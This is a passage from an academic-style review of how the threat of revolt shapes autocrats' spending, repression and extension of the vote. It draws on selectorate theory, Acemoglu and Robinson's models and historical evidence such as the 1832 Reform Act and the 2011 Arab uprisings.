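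As with the sixty generals, a ruler can please a small coalition cheaply with private goods. The amount he must pay each supporter depends on the size of the selectorate. Suppose he has 100 million dollars to spend and needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000. A rival could offer each supporter 100,000 dollars to desert him. But once in power, the rival could pick a new coalition of 1,000, and a person who helped him would have only a 1 per cent chance of being in it, so his offer is worth 1,000 dollars. The ruler can beat it by paying each supporter slightly more than that, or about a million dollars in all, which leaves him 99 million.

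In general, a ruler with revenue *R*, a coalition of *W* and a selectorate of *S* can keep about

*R(1 − W/S)*.

If a ruler needed 50,000 supporters instead of 1,000, he could keep only half the money. (This calculation leaves out public goods and assumes that a rival chooses his coalition at random.) Rulers therefore prefer many candidates for few positions. Communist rule opened high office to people of any background, so Stalin could promote a peasant's son such as Nikita Khrushchev, who knew how easily Stalin could replace him.

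This calculation leaves out most people living under an autocrat. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) tested a later version of the theory that includes both revolt and coup. An uprising endangers the privileges of the ruler's backers, who can defend him, join the rebels or remove him themselves. They support him in return for future payments, so they become reluctant to take risks for him once they doubt that he will last. A revolt too weak to defeat a loyal army may therefore succeed if the army is no longer sure of being paid.

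A ruler who mainly fears revolt enlarges his coalition, for instance by widening the vote. He then has to spend more of his revenue, with more of it going to public goods, so he can keep less for himself. If he mainly fears a coup, he purges unreliable supporters. The smaller coalition costs less to keep loyal, so he may be able to keep more.

To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith first estimated each leader's risk of revolution and coup from his health, his experience, the state of the economy and the existing institutions. These estimates predicted changes in institutions at least as well as actual revolts and coups did. Where both risks were high, institutions became volatile, with no clear direction overall.

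This is some of the most direct support for the idea that rulers respond to the threat of revolt even when no revolt happens. But the researchers calculated the risk of revolution themselves and did not observe what any ruler feared. An economic slump could raise their estimate and also lead to reform for another reason, such as pressure from foreign lenders.

Earlier tests of the theory drew stronger criticism. The 2003 book reported that larger coalitions went with more public goods and less corruption. But democracies also tend to have larger coalitions. To separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy in general, the book controlled only for the part of a standard democracy score that coalition and selectorate size could not account for. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that this method credited coalition size with every effect it shared with democracy. When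 they controlled for democracy directly, much of the evidence disappeared.

"Retesting Selectorate Theory" accepted the criticism of the book's method but not the conclusion. Its new tests controlled for aspects of democracy other than coalition size and found the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. This answers much of the statistical complaint, but the measure of coalition size was crude. It gave a country one point for each of four features, such as a civilian government or open competition for the highest office, so it had only five possible values. The results support the claim that governments answering to millions provide more than dictators do. They give weaker support to the claim that a dictator with 5,000 essential supporters provides more than one with 50.

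In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks questioned the theory's assumption that members of a small coalition fall with their ruler. She argued that many can outlast the ruler because they have power of their own from seniority or competence. A general whom the next ruler will also need risks less by being disloyal, so the current ruler must give him more than the formula implies to keep his support.

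### Keeping opponents apart

In Bueno de Mesquita's account, a ruler can ignore most people as long as they stay quiet. Mobutu Sese Seko took an enormous amount from Zaire and still ruled it for more than three decades. Acemoglu and colleagues proposed that kleptocrats like him last so long with so little support by dividing and ruling, which works where institutions are too weak to stop a ruler from taxing or rewarding whomever he likes.

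In their model, groups in society must cooperate to depose the ruler. If one group proposes this, the ruler taxes it punitively and gives the proceeds to the other groups whose agreement the proposer needs. The proposer would end up poorer and still under the same ruler. Since every group can foresee this, none proposes deposing him, and he never has to carry out the punishment or pay the bribe.

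The tax example shows how much he can gain from this. If the people are split into two equal groups, the north and the south, each group pays 12.5 and keeps 12.5 at a tax rate of 50 per cent. A joint revolt would give them 36 a year, or 18 each, so together they could hold him to 40 per cent. But if the north calls for revolt, he can offer the south all the tax he collects from the north. The south would then have 25 that year instead of 18. If it accepts, the revolt fails, and he can go on taxing both groups at 50 per cent.

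The south gains 7 for only one year. After that, the ruler taxes it as before, leaving it with 12.5 a year when it could have had 18. On these figures, the south should take the bribe only if it values a dollar next year at less than 56 cents today. If the ruler can add another 10 from foreign aid or a copper mine, even a group that values next year's dollar at 75 cents should accept. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise concluded that kleptocracy is more likely where opposition groups are short-sighted and where aid or natural resources give the ruler money to buy off opponents.

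Divide and rule makes the absence of revolt hard to interpret. The ruler may take too little to provoke a revolt, or he may take a great deal and have made everyone too afraid to propose one. To tell which, a researcher has to look at how much he takes and what happens to people who try to organise against him.

Mobutu both punished and rewarded opponents within his own elite, and a well-known example is Nguza Karl-i-Bond, a former foreign minister. In 1977, a court sentenced Nguza to death for treason. Mobutu made him foreign minister again in 1979 and prime minister in 1980. Nguza then fled abroad and denounced the regime, but he came back in the mid-1980s, and Mobutu sent him to Washington as ambassador. Other politicians could see that opposing Mobutu was dangerous and that he would reward them well for returning. Western governments cut off most of their aid in the early 1990s, and rebels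 drove Mobutu out in 1997. His fall fits the prediction about aid, but Rwanda and Uganda sent troops to help the rebels, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of aid mattered.

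## When rulers answer the threat with spending or votes (2000–2006)

A ruler who fears revolt can tax less, hire soldiers or keep his opponents divided. He can also pay people to stay quiet, or let them vote. Extending the vote is the hardest of these to explain, because it gives away power he wants to keep. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites did so in the nineteenth century because poorer citizens would not have believed a promise of future redistribution without it. They added coups to the argument in 2001 and published the fullest version in 2006.

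### What a revolution is worth

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), imagine a country in which a rich elite rules a poor majority. The rich are a share δ of the population and receive a share θ of its income. If the poor revolt, they always win and take everything the rich have, but the upheaval destroys a share μ of the country's income. If average income is *ȳ*, each poor person has

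*(1 − θ)ȳ / (1 − δ)*

before a revolution and

*(1 − μ)ȳ / (1 − δ)*

after it. Revolution therefore tempts the poor if θ is greater than μ, which means that the rich receive a larger share of income than the upheaval would destroy.

Suppose that average income is 100, and that the rich are a fifth of the population and receive 60 per cent of the income. Each poor person then has 50 and each rich person 300. Suppose also that a revolution would destroy half of all income and divide the rest among the poor. Each poor person would end up with 62.5, so revolt is tempting. If collecting taxes costs nothing, the elite can prevent a revolt by taxing everyone at 25 per cent and sharing the proceeds equally. Each poor person pays 12.5, receives 25 and ends up with 62.5, as much as a revolution would bring. Each rich person is left with 250, and agrees to this because a revolution would leave the rich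 with nothing.

This elite lives on its own property and takes nothing from the poor, so the threat of revolt leads to social spending rather than limiting theft. In another version in the book, the rulers are a group, such as an ethnic minority, that includes some poor people. They tax everyone and spend the revenue only on their own group, which is closer to kleptocracy.

Acemoglu and Robinson admit that few revolutions divide the spoils equally. In Grossman's model of competing kleptocrats, the rebel leader also wants to collect the taxes. If such a leader kept a fifth of the income that survived the revolution, each poor person would still have 50, and the elite could safely offer nothing.

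### When repression is cheaper

The elite can also repress. If repression costs a share κ of income, each rich person keeps 300(1 − κ). The tax leaves each of them 250, so they prefer repression if κ is less than one sixth.

Here too, a small gain for those in power can mean a large loss for everyone else. If repression costs 15 per cent of income, each rich person keeps 255, which is 5 more than under the tax. The poor lose their transfer, and Acemoglu and Robinson assume for simplicity that repression also destroys 15 per cent of their income, so each has 42.5 instead of 62.5. In a town of 100 people, the 20 rich would gain 100 in total and the 80 poor would lose 1,600.

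Surveillance and drones might lower κ. They might also raise μ, which in the book loosely covers how hard a revolution is to organise as well as how much it destroys.

### Why people doubt promises made under threat

In June 1381, English peasants angry about a poll tax and feudal labour services marched on London. Some entered the Tower and killed the Archbishop of Canterbury. The fourteen-year-old king, Richard II, met the rebels from Essex at Mile End and agreed to abolish villeinage, a form of serfdom, and many of them went home. The next day, he also agreed to the demands of the rebels from Kent. A squire killed their leader, Wat Tyler, during the meeting, but Richard repeated his promise and the crowd dispersed. Once the authorities regained control, Richard revoked the pardons he had granted, and the surviving leaders were executed. He kept none of his promises, arguing that they had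 no legal force because he had made them under threat.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the revolt to illustrate the commitment problem, in which people who hold power cannot bind themselves not to use it later. A threat of revolt seldom lasts, because marchers get tired, armies demobilise and harvests improve. Once the threat passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying.

A trader who delivers goods before being paid has a similar problem, but he can sue a customer who defaults. The poor cannot sue an elite that controls the courts. The trader can also ask for a postdated cheque, which lets him collect the money himself. The vote works similarly, because it lets the poor set the tax in later years, even when they can no longer revolt.

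Rebels sometimes accept a ruler's promise anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the rebels cannot be sure whether he will keep it, and that taking that risk may be better than fighting on.

### Frequent and rare threats

The value of a promise depends on how often the threat returns. Suppose revolt is possible this year but in only some later years. Suppose also that people hide their income if the government taxes it at more than 30 per cent, and that they value income a year from now at 90 per cent of income today. An extra 1 of income every year, starting now, is then worth 10 today.

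A revolution would give each poor person an extra 12.5 a year, worth 125 today. The vote would let the poor set the tax at 30 per cent every year, which would bring each of them an extra 15 a year, or 150 in all. If the elite only promises transfers, it will pay them this year and in later years when revolt is possible. If that is a proportion *q* of later years, transfers at the highest rate are worth

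*15(1 + 9q)*.

With a threat in nine years out of ten, they are worth about 137, more than the 125 from a revolution, so the poor accept them. With a threat in only two years out of ten, they are worth 42, so the elite has to offer the vote.

Rulers may therefore give welfare but not the vote to a population that can threaten revolt almost every year, and may extend the vote to one that rarely can. Acemoglu and Robinson think this could explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

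But the 2000 model left out repression. The book adds it, which makes the vote much less likely. In this example, the vote would cost each rich person 60 every year, or 600 in all, while repression costs them only in years when revolt is possible. If revolt is possible in two years out of ten, repression is cheaper than the vote as long as it takes less than about 71 per cent of their income in each of those years. If revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the alternative to repression is a transfer that costs each rich person about 55 in each of those years, so repression is cheaper only if it takes less than about 18 per cent of their income. An elite that faces unrest once in a generation may therefore accept very expensive repression to avoid sharing power permanently.

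The result linking rare threats to the vote has also needed correction. Acemoglu and Robinson revised the original paper in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in The Journal of Politics, identifies the corrected part as the original paper's first proposition, which contains this result.

The example shows one weakness of the original proposition. Suppose the threat arises in half of all years, and everyone expects the elite to extend the vote the next time it does. Transfers this year plus the vote later are worth about 138 to each poor person, so the poor will not revolt now. The elite can put off the vote, and will have the same reason to put it off next time. But if the poor expect the elite to keep putting it off forever, they will revolt. On these figures, when a threat arises in roughly 31 to 81 per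 cent of years, the elite cannot settle into either always extending the vote or always paying transfers.

People could try to enforce a promise of continued transfers by threatening to revolt at the next opportunity if the elite stops them in calm years. Acemoglu and Robinson find that this threat lets transfers prevent revolution in more cases, but not in all. The option of extending the vote also weakens the threat, because an elite that has broken its promise can still avoid a revolution by democratising.

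### Taking the vote back

The vote solves the commitment problem only if the elite cannot easily withdraw it, which Acemoglu and Robinson assumed in 2000. Their later book gives a reason why withdrawing it may be hard. After Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867, the Conservative and Liberal parties set up clubs and networks of organisers across the country to win over the new voters. People who have invested in such organisations have more reason to defend elections, and the organisations help them act together.

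In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) allowed for the rich to overthrow a democracy in a coup, which destroys part of everyone's income that year. The rich are most tempted to do so in a recession, when there is less income to lose, and in a very unequal country, where the poor vote for high taxes. The poor can promise lower taxes to prevent a coup, but the rich don't believe them, because the poor can raise taxes again once the danger has passed. A very unequal country may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912, and coups overthrew its democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

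### Inequality and movable wealth

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy is most likely at intermediate levels of inequality. If the rich in the example received half the income or less, the poor would not want a revolution, and the elite could keep power without redistributing income. If the rich received more than about 63 per cent, even a democracy that taxed at 30 per cent would leave the poor with less than a revolution would, so the elite would have to repress them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that relative equality helps explain why Singapore has faced little pressure for democracy, and that great inequality helps explain why the elites of El Salvador and South Africa repressed their populations for so long.

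Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* groups the political scientist Carles Boix with Acemoglu and Robinson, but he reached a different conclusion about equality. In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), he argued that more equality makes democracy more likely because voters would demand less from the rich. In his account, the rich compare what they would lose in taxes with what it would take to keep the poor out of power by force.

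If the rich receive 60 per cent of income, a democratic tax of 30 per cent costs them a fifth of what they have; if they receive 40 per cent, it costs them 15 per cent. Suppose that keeping the poor from power by force would cost the rich 17 per cent of what they have. Boix would then expect them to accept democracy only in the more equal country. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect no democracy there, because the poor already have 75 each and would not revolt to end up with 62.5. The disagreement is largely about whether excluding a fairly contented population costs anything. If a ruler must pay for police and informers even in quiet times, Boix's prediction is more plausible.

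Boix also argued that the rich have less to fear from democracy if they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then have to tax it lightly. This protects bankers but not landowners, whose fields cannot be moved. If voters could tax the rich in the original example at only 10 per cent, democracy would cost each rich person 20 instead of 60. Repression, at 15 per cent of income, would cost 45, so they would accept democracy. Landowners facing the 30 per cent tax would still repress. By the same reasoning, rulers who live off an oilfield have a great deal to lose from an election, because they cannot move it abroad.

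Acemoglu and Robinson agree with Boix that democracy is more dangerous to an elite whose property is easy to tax, especially land. But their model raises a difficulty for his argument, because movable wealth may reconcile the rich to democracy while giving the poor less reason to settle for it. At a tax rate of 10 per cent, for example, democracy would leave each poor person with 55, less than the 62.5 they would get from a revolution.

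### Can the poor act as one?

All these calculations treat the poor as a single person, which leaves them open to Tullock's objection about staying at home. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that rebels can reserve the spoils for people who take part. In the town of 100 people, the rich earn 6,000 between them, and 3,000 of that would survive a revolution. If it takes 50 people to win and only they share the 3,000, each gains 60 a year, which is more than a poor person's whole income, while anyone who stays at home gains nothing.

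Some rebels have worked this way. The political scientist Samuel Popkin found that the Viet Minh, Vietnam's communist-led independence movement, gave private plots to peasants who cooperated, although the party preferred collective farms. Peasants in the south who had received land then made a special effort to warn the movement's organisers about French soldiers. In Zimbabwe, Norma Kriger interviewed former guerrillas and found that they had joined for personal gain, especially higher status in their villages.

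This reply works best when people are fighting over land or goods, because rebels can deny a farm to a neighbour who stayed at home more easily than they can deny him free elections. Rulers can use the same method, and usually have more to give away. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, local officials paid killers in cash, food and drink, and could use their control over land to recruit more of them.

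Even if the rewards are large enough, each person may stay at home because she expects everyone else to. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge this possibility in a footnote and assume that leaders can overcome it. The model therefore leaves out the problem that Kuran and Lohmann studied, and with it much of what makes revolt rare and hard to predict. It describes what a ruler should do if he believes his subjects can act together, but does little to explain when they can.

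### Divided elites

The elite may also be divided, and one faction may extend the vote because it expects the new voters to support it against another, even if nobody is threatening to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson considered this explanation in 2000, along with changing values and pressure from the middle class. They accepted that all three had probably helped extend the vote, especially to women, but thought the threat of revolution had mattered most when Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended it to poorer men.

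In *Democracy by mistake*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined every democratisation since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice by those in power could help to explain at most a third of them. That third includes cases where rulers wanted to outbid elite rivals as well as cases where they feared revolution. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and blundered, for instance by calling an election or starting a war that they then lost. This is a serious problem for a theory in which elites calculate correctly, but less of one for the idea that revolt matters, because one common mistake was to ignore popular unrest until it brought the ruler down.

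Elites may also misjudge how the population will interpret a concession. In *Democratization or Repression*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a modest concession can look like weakness. People who do not know how easily the elite could repress them may take a small payment as a sign that repression would be difficult, and demand more. The elite may then have to choose between repression and full democracy, even where people would have accepted a transfer if they had known how strong the elite was.

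### Coups in response to unrest

The 2001 model includes coups by the rich against democracies but omits coups that replace one autocrat with another. The omitted kind is far more common than revolution. Dorsch and Maarek report that elite coups accounted for 75 per cent of irregular changes of leader in autocracies between 1875 and 2004, excluding foreign interventions.

In Dorsch and Maarek's model, the elite can prevent a revolt by replacing the ruler, but they will also remove him if he takes too little from the economy for them. Replacing him costs them less than democracy would. In the original example, a transfer large enough to prevent revolt costs each rich person 50. If a coup could prevent it at a cost of 20 each, they would choose the coup, and the population would get a new ruler but no transfer.

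Alexander Galetovic and Ricardo Sanhueza assumed that unrest makes a coup easier to carry out. Brett Casper and Scott Tyson argued that protests help plotters coordinate, because the crowds show everyone in the elite how weak the ruler is. In a 2010 model of military dictatorship by Acemoglu and two colleagues, an army strong enough to prevent a revolution may carry out a coup itself.

Dorsch and Maarek tested the connection with data from sub-Saharan Africa and found that coups became more likely as popular unrest intensified. Their results, from a statistical method designed to separate the effect of unrest from other causes of coups, suggested that unrest does lead to coups. This supports the view that autocrats have reason to fear a discontented population even where revolutions are rare. It is weaker evidence that the elite uses coups to calm the population, because coups would also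 follow unrest if crowds merely made plotting easier or showed plotters that the ruler was weak.

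## What the historical record says about revolt, votes and social spending

The threat of revolt can influence rulers even when nobody revolts, so a historical test needs a sign other than actual revolts that rulers were afraid. Economists have looked for events that should have frightened a country's rulers without changing much else about the country. They have done this most successfully in studying voting rights, because records of who could vote go back two centuries.

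### Revolutions abroad and votes at home

In February 1848, Parisians drove out King Louis-Philippe. This showed people in Denmark and the Netherlands, and their kings, that a revolt could succeed, though people there had not suddenly become poorer or angrier. In March, a crowd gathered outside the palace in Copenhagen, and King Frederick VII promised reforms that included a wider vote. The Dutch king also agreed to reforms that month.

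In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used this kind of spillover to measure the threat of revolt in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They defined a revolution as a month or more in which at least two armed blocs with substantial popular support controlled important parts of the state. They left out coups and civil wars and based their main results on 16 major revolutions. For 12 Western European countries, they compared the number of revolutions elsewhere each year with the share of adult men who could vote.

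Each extra revolution abroad went with a rise of almost two percentage points in that share. This is an average. In most years, most countries changed nothing, while a few gave the vote to a large new group. Aidt and Jensen also report a long-run effect of about 30 points, but that figure describes a Europe with an extra revolution every year. In their equation,

*share this year = 0.93 × share last year + 1.86 × revolutions abroad + other factors*,

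so after a single revolution, the gain of 1.86 points shrinks by 7 per cent a year.

They also studied the timing of reforms. One more revolution abroad raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75 per cent. That would raise a 4 per cent chance of reform to nearly 7 per cent. The effect was smaller when they added countries in southern and eastern Europe, which brought the total to as many as 21. They had expected this, because rulers in the east often turned to repression instead of reform, and the researchers could not measure repression there.

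Liberal ideas might have spread across Europe and caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen controlled for the number of prominent liberal writers in each country, and this made little difference to their results. They also estimated that a revolution 500 kilometres away added about 2.4 percentage points to the share of men who could vote, while one 1,500 kilometres away added half a point. Fear of revolution should fade with distance, but the influence of ideas might too, so this pattern fits both explanations.

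Aidt and Jensen also checked, with mixed results, whether governments were merely following a fashion for reform. If they were, reforms abroad should have had as much influence as revolutions. Reforms abroad had no effect on the share of men who could vote, but they made a country more likely to pass its own reform in the same year. Aidt and Jensen read the second result as another sign of fear, since reform in a neighbouring country suggests that its rulers felt threatened. It could equally be imitation. Even so, they calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the effect of revolutions.

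The effect was also weaker in more unequal countries, where the rich had more to lose from letting the poor vote. This fits Boix's argument that equality helps democracy, but it does not rule out Acemoglu and Robinson's view that very equal countries face little pressure to democratise, because none of the countries with data on inequality was very equal.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

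Britain's Reform Act of 1832 allows a closer look at who feared revolt, which averages across a dozen countries cannot show. Before the Act, at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and most of the fast-growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament. The Whig party under Earl Grey wanted a limited reform, which the Tory party opposed. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began smashing threshing machines and burning hayricks, and over the following months these Swing riots spread across much of the countryside. The general election of April to June 1831 was in effect a referendum on reform.

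In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Among constituencies with similar political histories, each extra riot raised the share of seats that went to reformers by about half a percentage point. That share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. On this estimate, the riots account for about 5 points of the 14-point rise.

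The amount of rioting near a constituency did not predict its result in 1830, before most of the riots happened. This is evidence against the possibility that riots broke out where voters were already turning against the Tories for some other reason. The riots spread along the roads from the Kent village of Sevenoaks, so places further away had fewer. When Aidt and Franck counted only the differences in rioting that this distance explains, the estimated effect on votes was about five times as large, enough to account for the whole swing to the reformers. This method assumes that distance from Sevenoaks influenced votes only through the riots. That is a strong assumption because Sevenoaks is close to London, although they did allow for each constituency's links with the capital.

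The reform did not give the vote to the labourers who had rioted. It raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the population to 4–6 per cent, mainly by adding people with some property. Aidt and Franck argue that existing voters feared the rioters would ally with discontented people of the middle and upper classes, and hoped reform would satisfy these potential allies. The concession therefore went to people who might have led a revolution. The courts hanged 19 of the rioters and sent nearly 500 to Australia.

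Fear of the riots seems to have had less influence inside Parliament. On 22 March 1831, before the election, the House of Commons had approved the reform bill at its second reading by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared how members voted with what had happened in the areas they represented. Rural riots had no effect, and violence in towns had less effect than petitions and peaceful meetings. Members were also more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats. Because the majority was so narrow, Aidt and Franck estimate that urban violence, peaceful agitation and self-interest were each strong enough to have decided the result.

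The riots had peaked months earlier, so members had already had time to become frightened. But most members lived outside their constituencies, while voters there had seen the damage themselves. In the 1831 election, too, riots 50 to 75 kilometres from a constituency made no difference to its result. The effect of petitions is also hard to separate from that of fear, because a member who received thousands of signatures learned both what people wanted and how many of them might take to the streets.

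Aidt and Franck claim only that the threat of revolution mattered at one of the five hurdles the bill had to clear. They think Parliament would have reformed itself eventually without the riots, but not in 1832. The threat may have mattered at another hurdle too. In May 1832, after unrest in the industrial towns, King William IV promised to create new lords if the bill needed their votes, but statistics cannot establish whether he did so out of fear of revolution.

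### Evidence from outside Europe

Droughts provide a similar test for sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. A drought can cause riots by making people poorer and driving them into crowded cities, and no government chooses when one happens. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* that riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. But a drought also cuts a government's revenue. A ruler who can no longer pay his soldiers or supporters might give way even without riots, so the estimate may include changes that the riots didn't cause.

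In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), the political scientist Adam Przeworski used worldwide data going back to the first representative institutions. He concluded that governments extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, but extended it to women because parties hoped to win their support. A government may therefore widen the vote without fearing a revolution, and a researcher who counts every extension as a response to revolt will exaggerate the effect of that fear.

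### Elites, armies and educated workers

Some of this evidence also fits theories in which elites fought one another and the poor mattered little. The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that the industrial revolution created new groups of property owners who wanted the vote as protection from the state. The Reform Act largely fits this account, since it gave votes to property owners and seats to industrial cities, and the Whigs expected both to support them. Grey and his colleagues had also wanted reform long before the Swing riots. But competition within the elite does not explain why voters near the riots swung towards reform more than voters elsewhere. That competition had produced a party ready to pass reform, and the riots seem to have helped the party win.

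Reformers could also use the fear of revolution against their opponents. Grey told the House of Lords in November 1830 that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He may have believed this, or simply thought it the argument most likely to persuade reluctant lords. Either way, it would work only on people who thought a revolution was possible. Aidt and Jensen accept that revolutions abroad may also have strengthened the reformers within a divided elite.

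The economist Roger Congleton objects that no country had a large revolt before every liberal reform, and that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. The absence of a revolt proves little, because a concession made in time prevents one. The failed demonstrations are a better objection, and the European figures partly support it. A revolution abroad made reform more likely, but in most cases the neighbouring countries still did not reform that year.

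Treisman's finding that most democratisations began with a ruler's mistake is also compatible with these results. He studied moves to democracy, whereas Aidt and Jensen counted extensions of the vote, many of which left the old elite in charge. Their statistics also cannot show whether a ruler conceded shrewdly or in panic. Frederick VII may have calculated that he would lose less by granting a constitution than by facing a revolution, or he may have overestimated the danger and given away more than he needed to.

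Rulers may also have widened the vote because they needed soldiers. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews explanations for the rise of democracy to ask whether automation could undo it, and finds this one more convincing than fear of revolt. On this view, governments that relied on mass armies gave men political rights in return for risking their lives. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars.

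Aidt and Jensen's data give the army explanation some support. A year at war raised the share of men who could vote by 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points, about twice as much as a revolution abroad, though war had no clear effect on the timing of reforms. The two influences are hardest to separate between 1917 and 1919, when the First World War and the Russian Revolution overlapped. The Netherlands, Sweden and Norway all widened the vote in those years although they had stayed neutral, which suggests that they were not rewarding men for fighting. However, the Dutch had kept a large conscript army mobilised throughout the war. The effect of revolutions is almost the same when the data stop in 1913, so it does not depend on this period.

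Von Knebel also considers the growing value of educated workers, which gave employers a reason to accept public schooling and gave workers more bargaining power. He concedes that the gains from schooling took decades to arrive and were too widely spread to interest any single factory owner. Aidt and Jensen found no clear link between schooling and the vote, but their only measure of schooling was whether more than 60 per cent of children were enrolled in primary school. If rulers did share power because they needed soldiers or skilled workers, machines that replaced both could weaken people's position even where nobody would have revolted.

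Von Knebel concludes that fear of being overthrown is unlikely to have been the driving force behind modern democracy. His main evidence is that countries with heavily armed populations are not much more likely to be democracies. He also cites Libya, where people owned 15.5 guns per 100 inhabitants but still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. But private gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat of revolt, since the Swing rioters mostly used fire and hammers and the crowds in Leipzig were unarmed.

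Von Knebel also excludes revolutions and studies only transitions that a regime's own leaders began or assisted, partly because these tend to last longer. But such transitions include reforms by elites who feared revolt, which is how Acemoglu and Robinson, whom he cites, explain the European reforms. The studies of revolutions abroad and of the Swing riots measure fear of revolt more directly than gun ownership does, and they show that it affected when reform came and how much support it had. They do not show that fear mattered more than war or rivalry within the elite, so von Knebel may still be right that it was not the main cause.

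### Pensions and shorter working hours

Otto von Bismarck's insurance laws are the best-known case of a government using welfare to keep workers from socialism. Germany banned socialist organisations in 1878. In an 1881 message to parliament, the emperor said that repressing the socialists would not be enough and that the state must also improve workers' welfare. Germany then introduced health insurance for workers in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability pensions in 1889.

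Voters could not remove Bismarck, whom the emperor had appointed, but German men could already vote for the national parliament. Bismarck therefore had reason to court workers as voters even if he did not expect them to revolt. If he hoped to draw them away from the socialists, he failed, because the socialist share of the vote rose from under 8 per cent in 1878 to almost 20 per cent in 1890.

Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, argue that the Russian Revolution of 1917 frightened elites in other countries into shortening the working day and expanding social transfers. They judged how credible the threat of revolution was in each country by representation at the 1919 meeting of the Communist International, or Comintern, which the Bolsheviks founded that year to support revolutionaries abroad. States that faced a greater threat expanded several kinds of social policy further,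 and some of the differences lasted for decades. Rasmussen and Knutsen also used archives to trace how the elite's fears led to concessions in Norway, where the Labour Party joined the Comintern and parliament passed an eight-hour day in the same year.

A country whose revolutionaries were organised enough to take part in the Comintern probably also had strong trade unions, which could win shorter hours through strikes. Several of the countries were also extending the vote to more people at the time, and new voters could demand welfare without threatening revolt. In Norway, voters could already remove the government. The study is therefore better evidence that wealthy and powerful people make concessions to avoid a revolution than that autocrats do.

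Some of the differences lasted for decades, which is a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's model. In the model, an elite stops paying for welfare once the danger of revolt has passed, unless it has extended the vote. One possible explanation is that some welfare programmes are hard to withdraw. A ruler who cancels a pension that people have paid into for twenty years angers all of them at once, so they have more reason to trust the pension than a promise of cheap bread.

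Knutsen and Rasmussen make a similar argument about autocracies in *The Autocratic Welfare State* (2018), using data on 140 countries from the 1880s onward. They found that autocracies were as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions but covered fewer groups of people. Autocracies with pensions were also less likely to break down.

Knutsen and Rasmussen describe these pensions as benefits for groups whose support the regime needs. A ruler who gives pensions only to officers and civil servants may be guarding against a coup, and the rest of the population gains nothing. It is also uncertain whether pensions help regimes survive, because a secure regime may find it easier to set up a pension scheme. This evidence suggests that autocrats buy support with welfare, but it does not show that fear of a popular revolt makes them provide it to everyone.

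The Arab uprisings of 2011 prompted broader and faster spending. Within days of the Tunisian president's flight in January, Kuwait announced a grant of 1,000 dinars (about 3,500 dollars) for every citizen and free basic food for more than a year. The gift officially marked anniversaries of the country's independence and liberation, so the government might have given part of it anyway. In February and March, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced programmes worth about 130 billion dollars. They combined co-optation with repression, including half a million homes and 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

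Bahrain's king offered 1,000 dinars to every family three days before protests planned for 14 February. People protested anyway, and in March the government crushed the uprising with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces. Saudi Arabia saw only limited protests, but it also banned demonstrations and sent large numbers of police onto the streets, so this does not prove that its spending worked. The timing of the handouts is good evidence that the rulers were afraid, but much weaker evidence about whether they needed to spend so much or how long they would have kept paying without oil.

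### Who paid for the concessions

None of these studies measured what rulers took for themselves, so they did not test whether fear of revolt also restrains theft. Greater social spending does not show that rulers took less, because the money can come from elsewhere. Workers paid two thirds of the contributions to Bismarck's health insurance and employers paid the rest. Saudi Arabia could pay for its programmes out of oil that sold for more than 100 dollars a barrel during much of 2011. A ruler whose revenue rises by 20 can give 15 of it to the population and still have 5 more to keep.

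The vote could restrain theft indirectly, by creating a parliament that examines the accounts and can remove ministers. But the number of people who can vote is a poor measure of whether a parliament can do this. Many of the reforms that Aidt and Jensen counted left the old elite in control of an upper house with a veto.

A direct test would compare how much the same ruler took when he felt safe and when he felt threatened, but rulers hide what they take. The best-known estimates, such as those for Suharto and Marcos, became possible only after the rulers had fallen. These totals do not show whether a ruler stole less when he was most afraid. He may even have stolen more then, as Olson would expect of a ruler who did not think he would last.

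## When soldiers and police refuse orders

A ruler who does not want to spend money or share power can try to crush a revolt, but he needs other people to do it. Even an enormous crowd seldom beats an army that keeps firing, but a much smaller one may win if the army stops. Soldiers, police or officials defect when they change sides or refuse to carry out orders. This includes a policeman who reports sick to avoid policing a march and a colonel who brings his regiment over to the crowd.

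*Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while security forces are more likely to desert or change sides when the opposition is armed.

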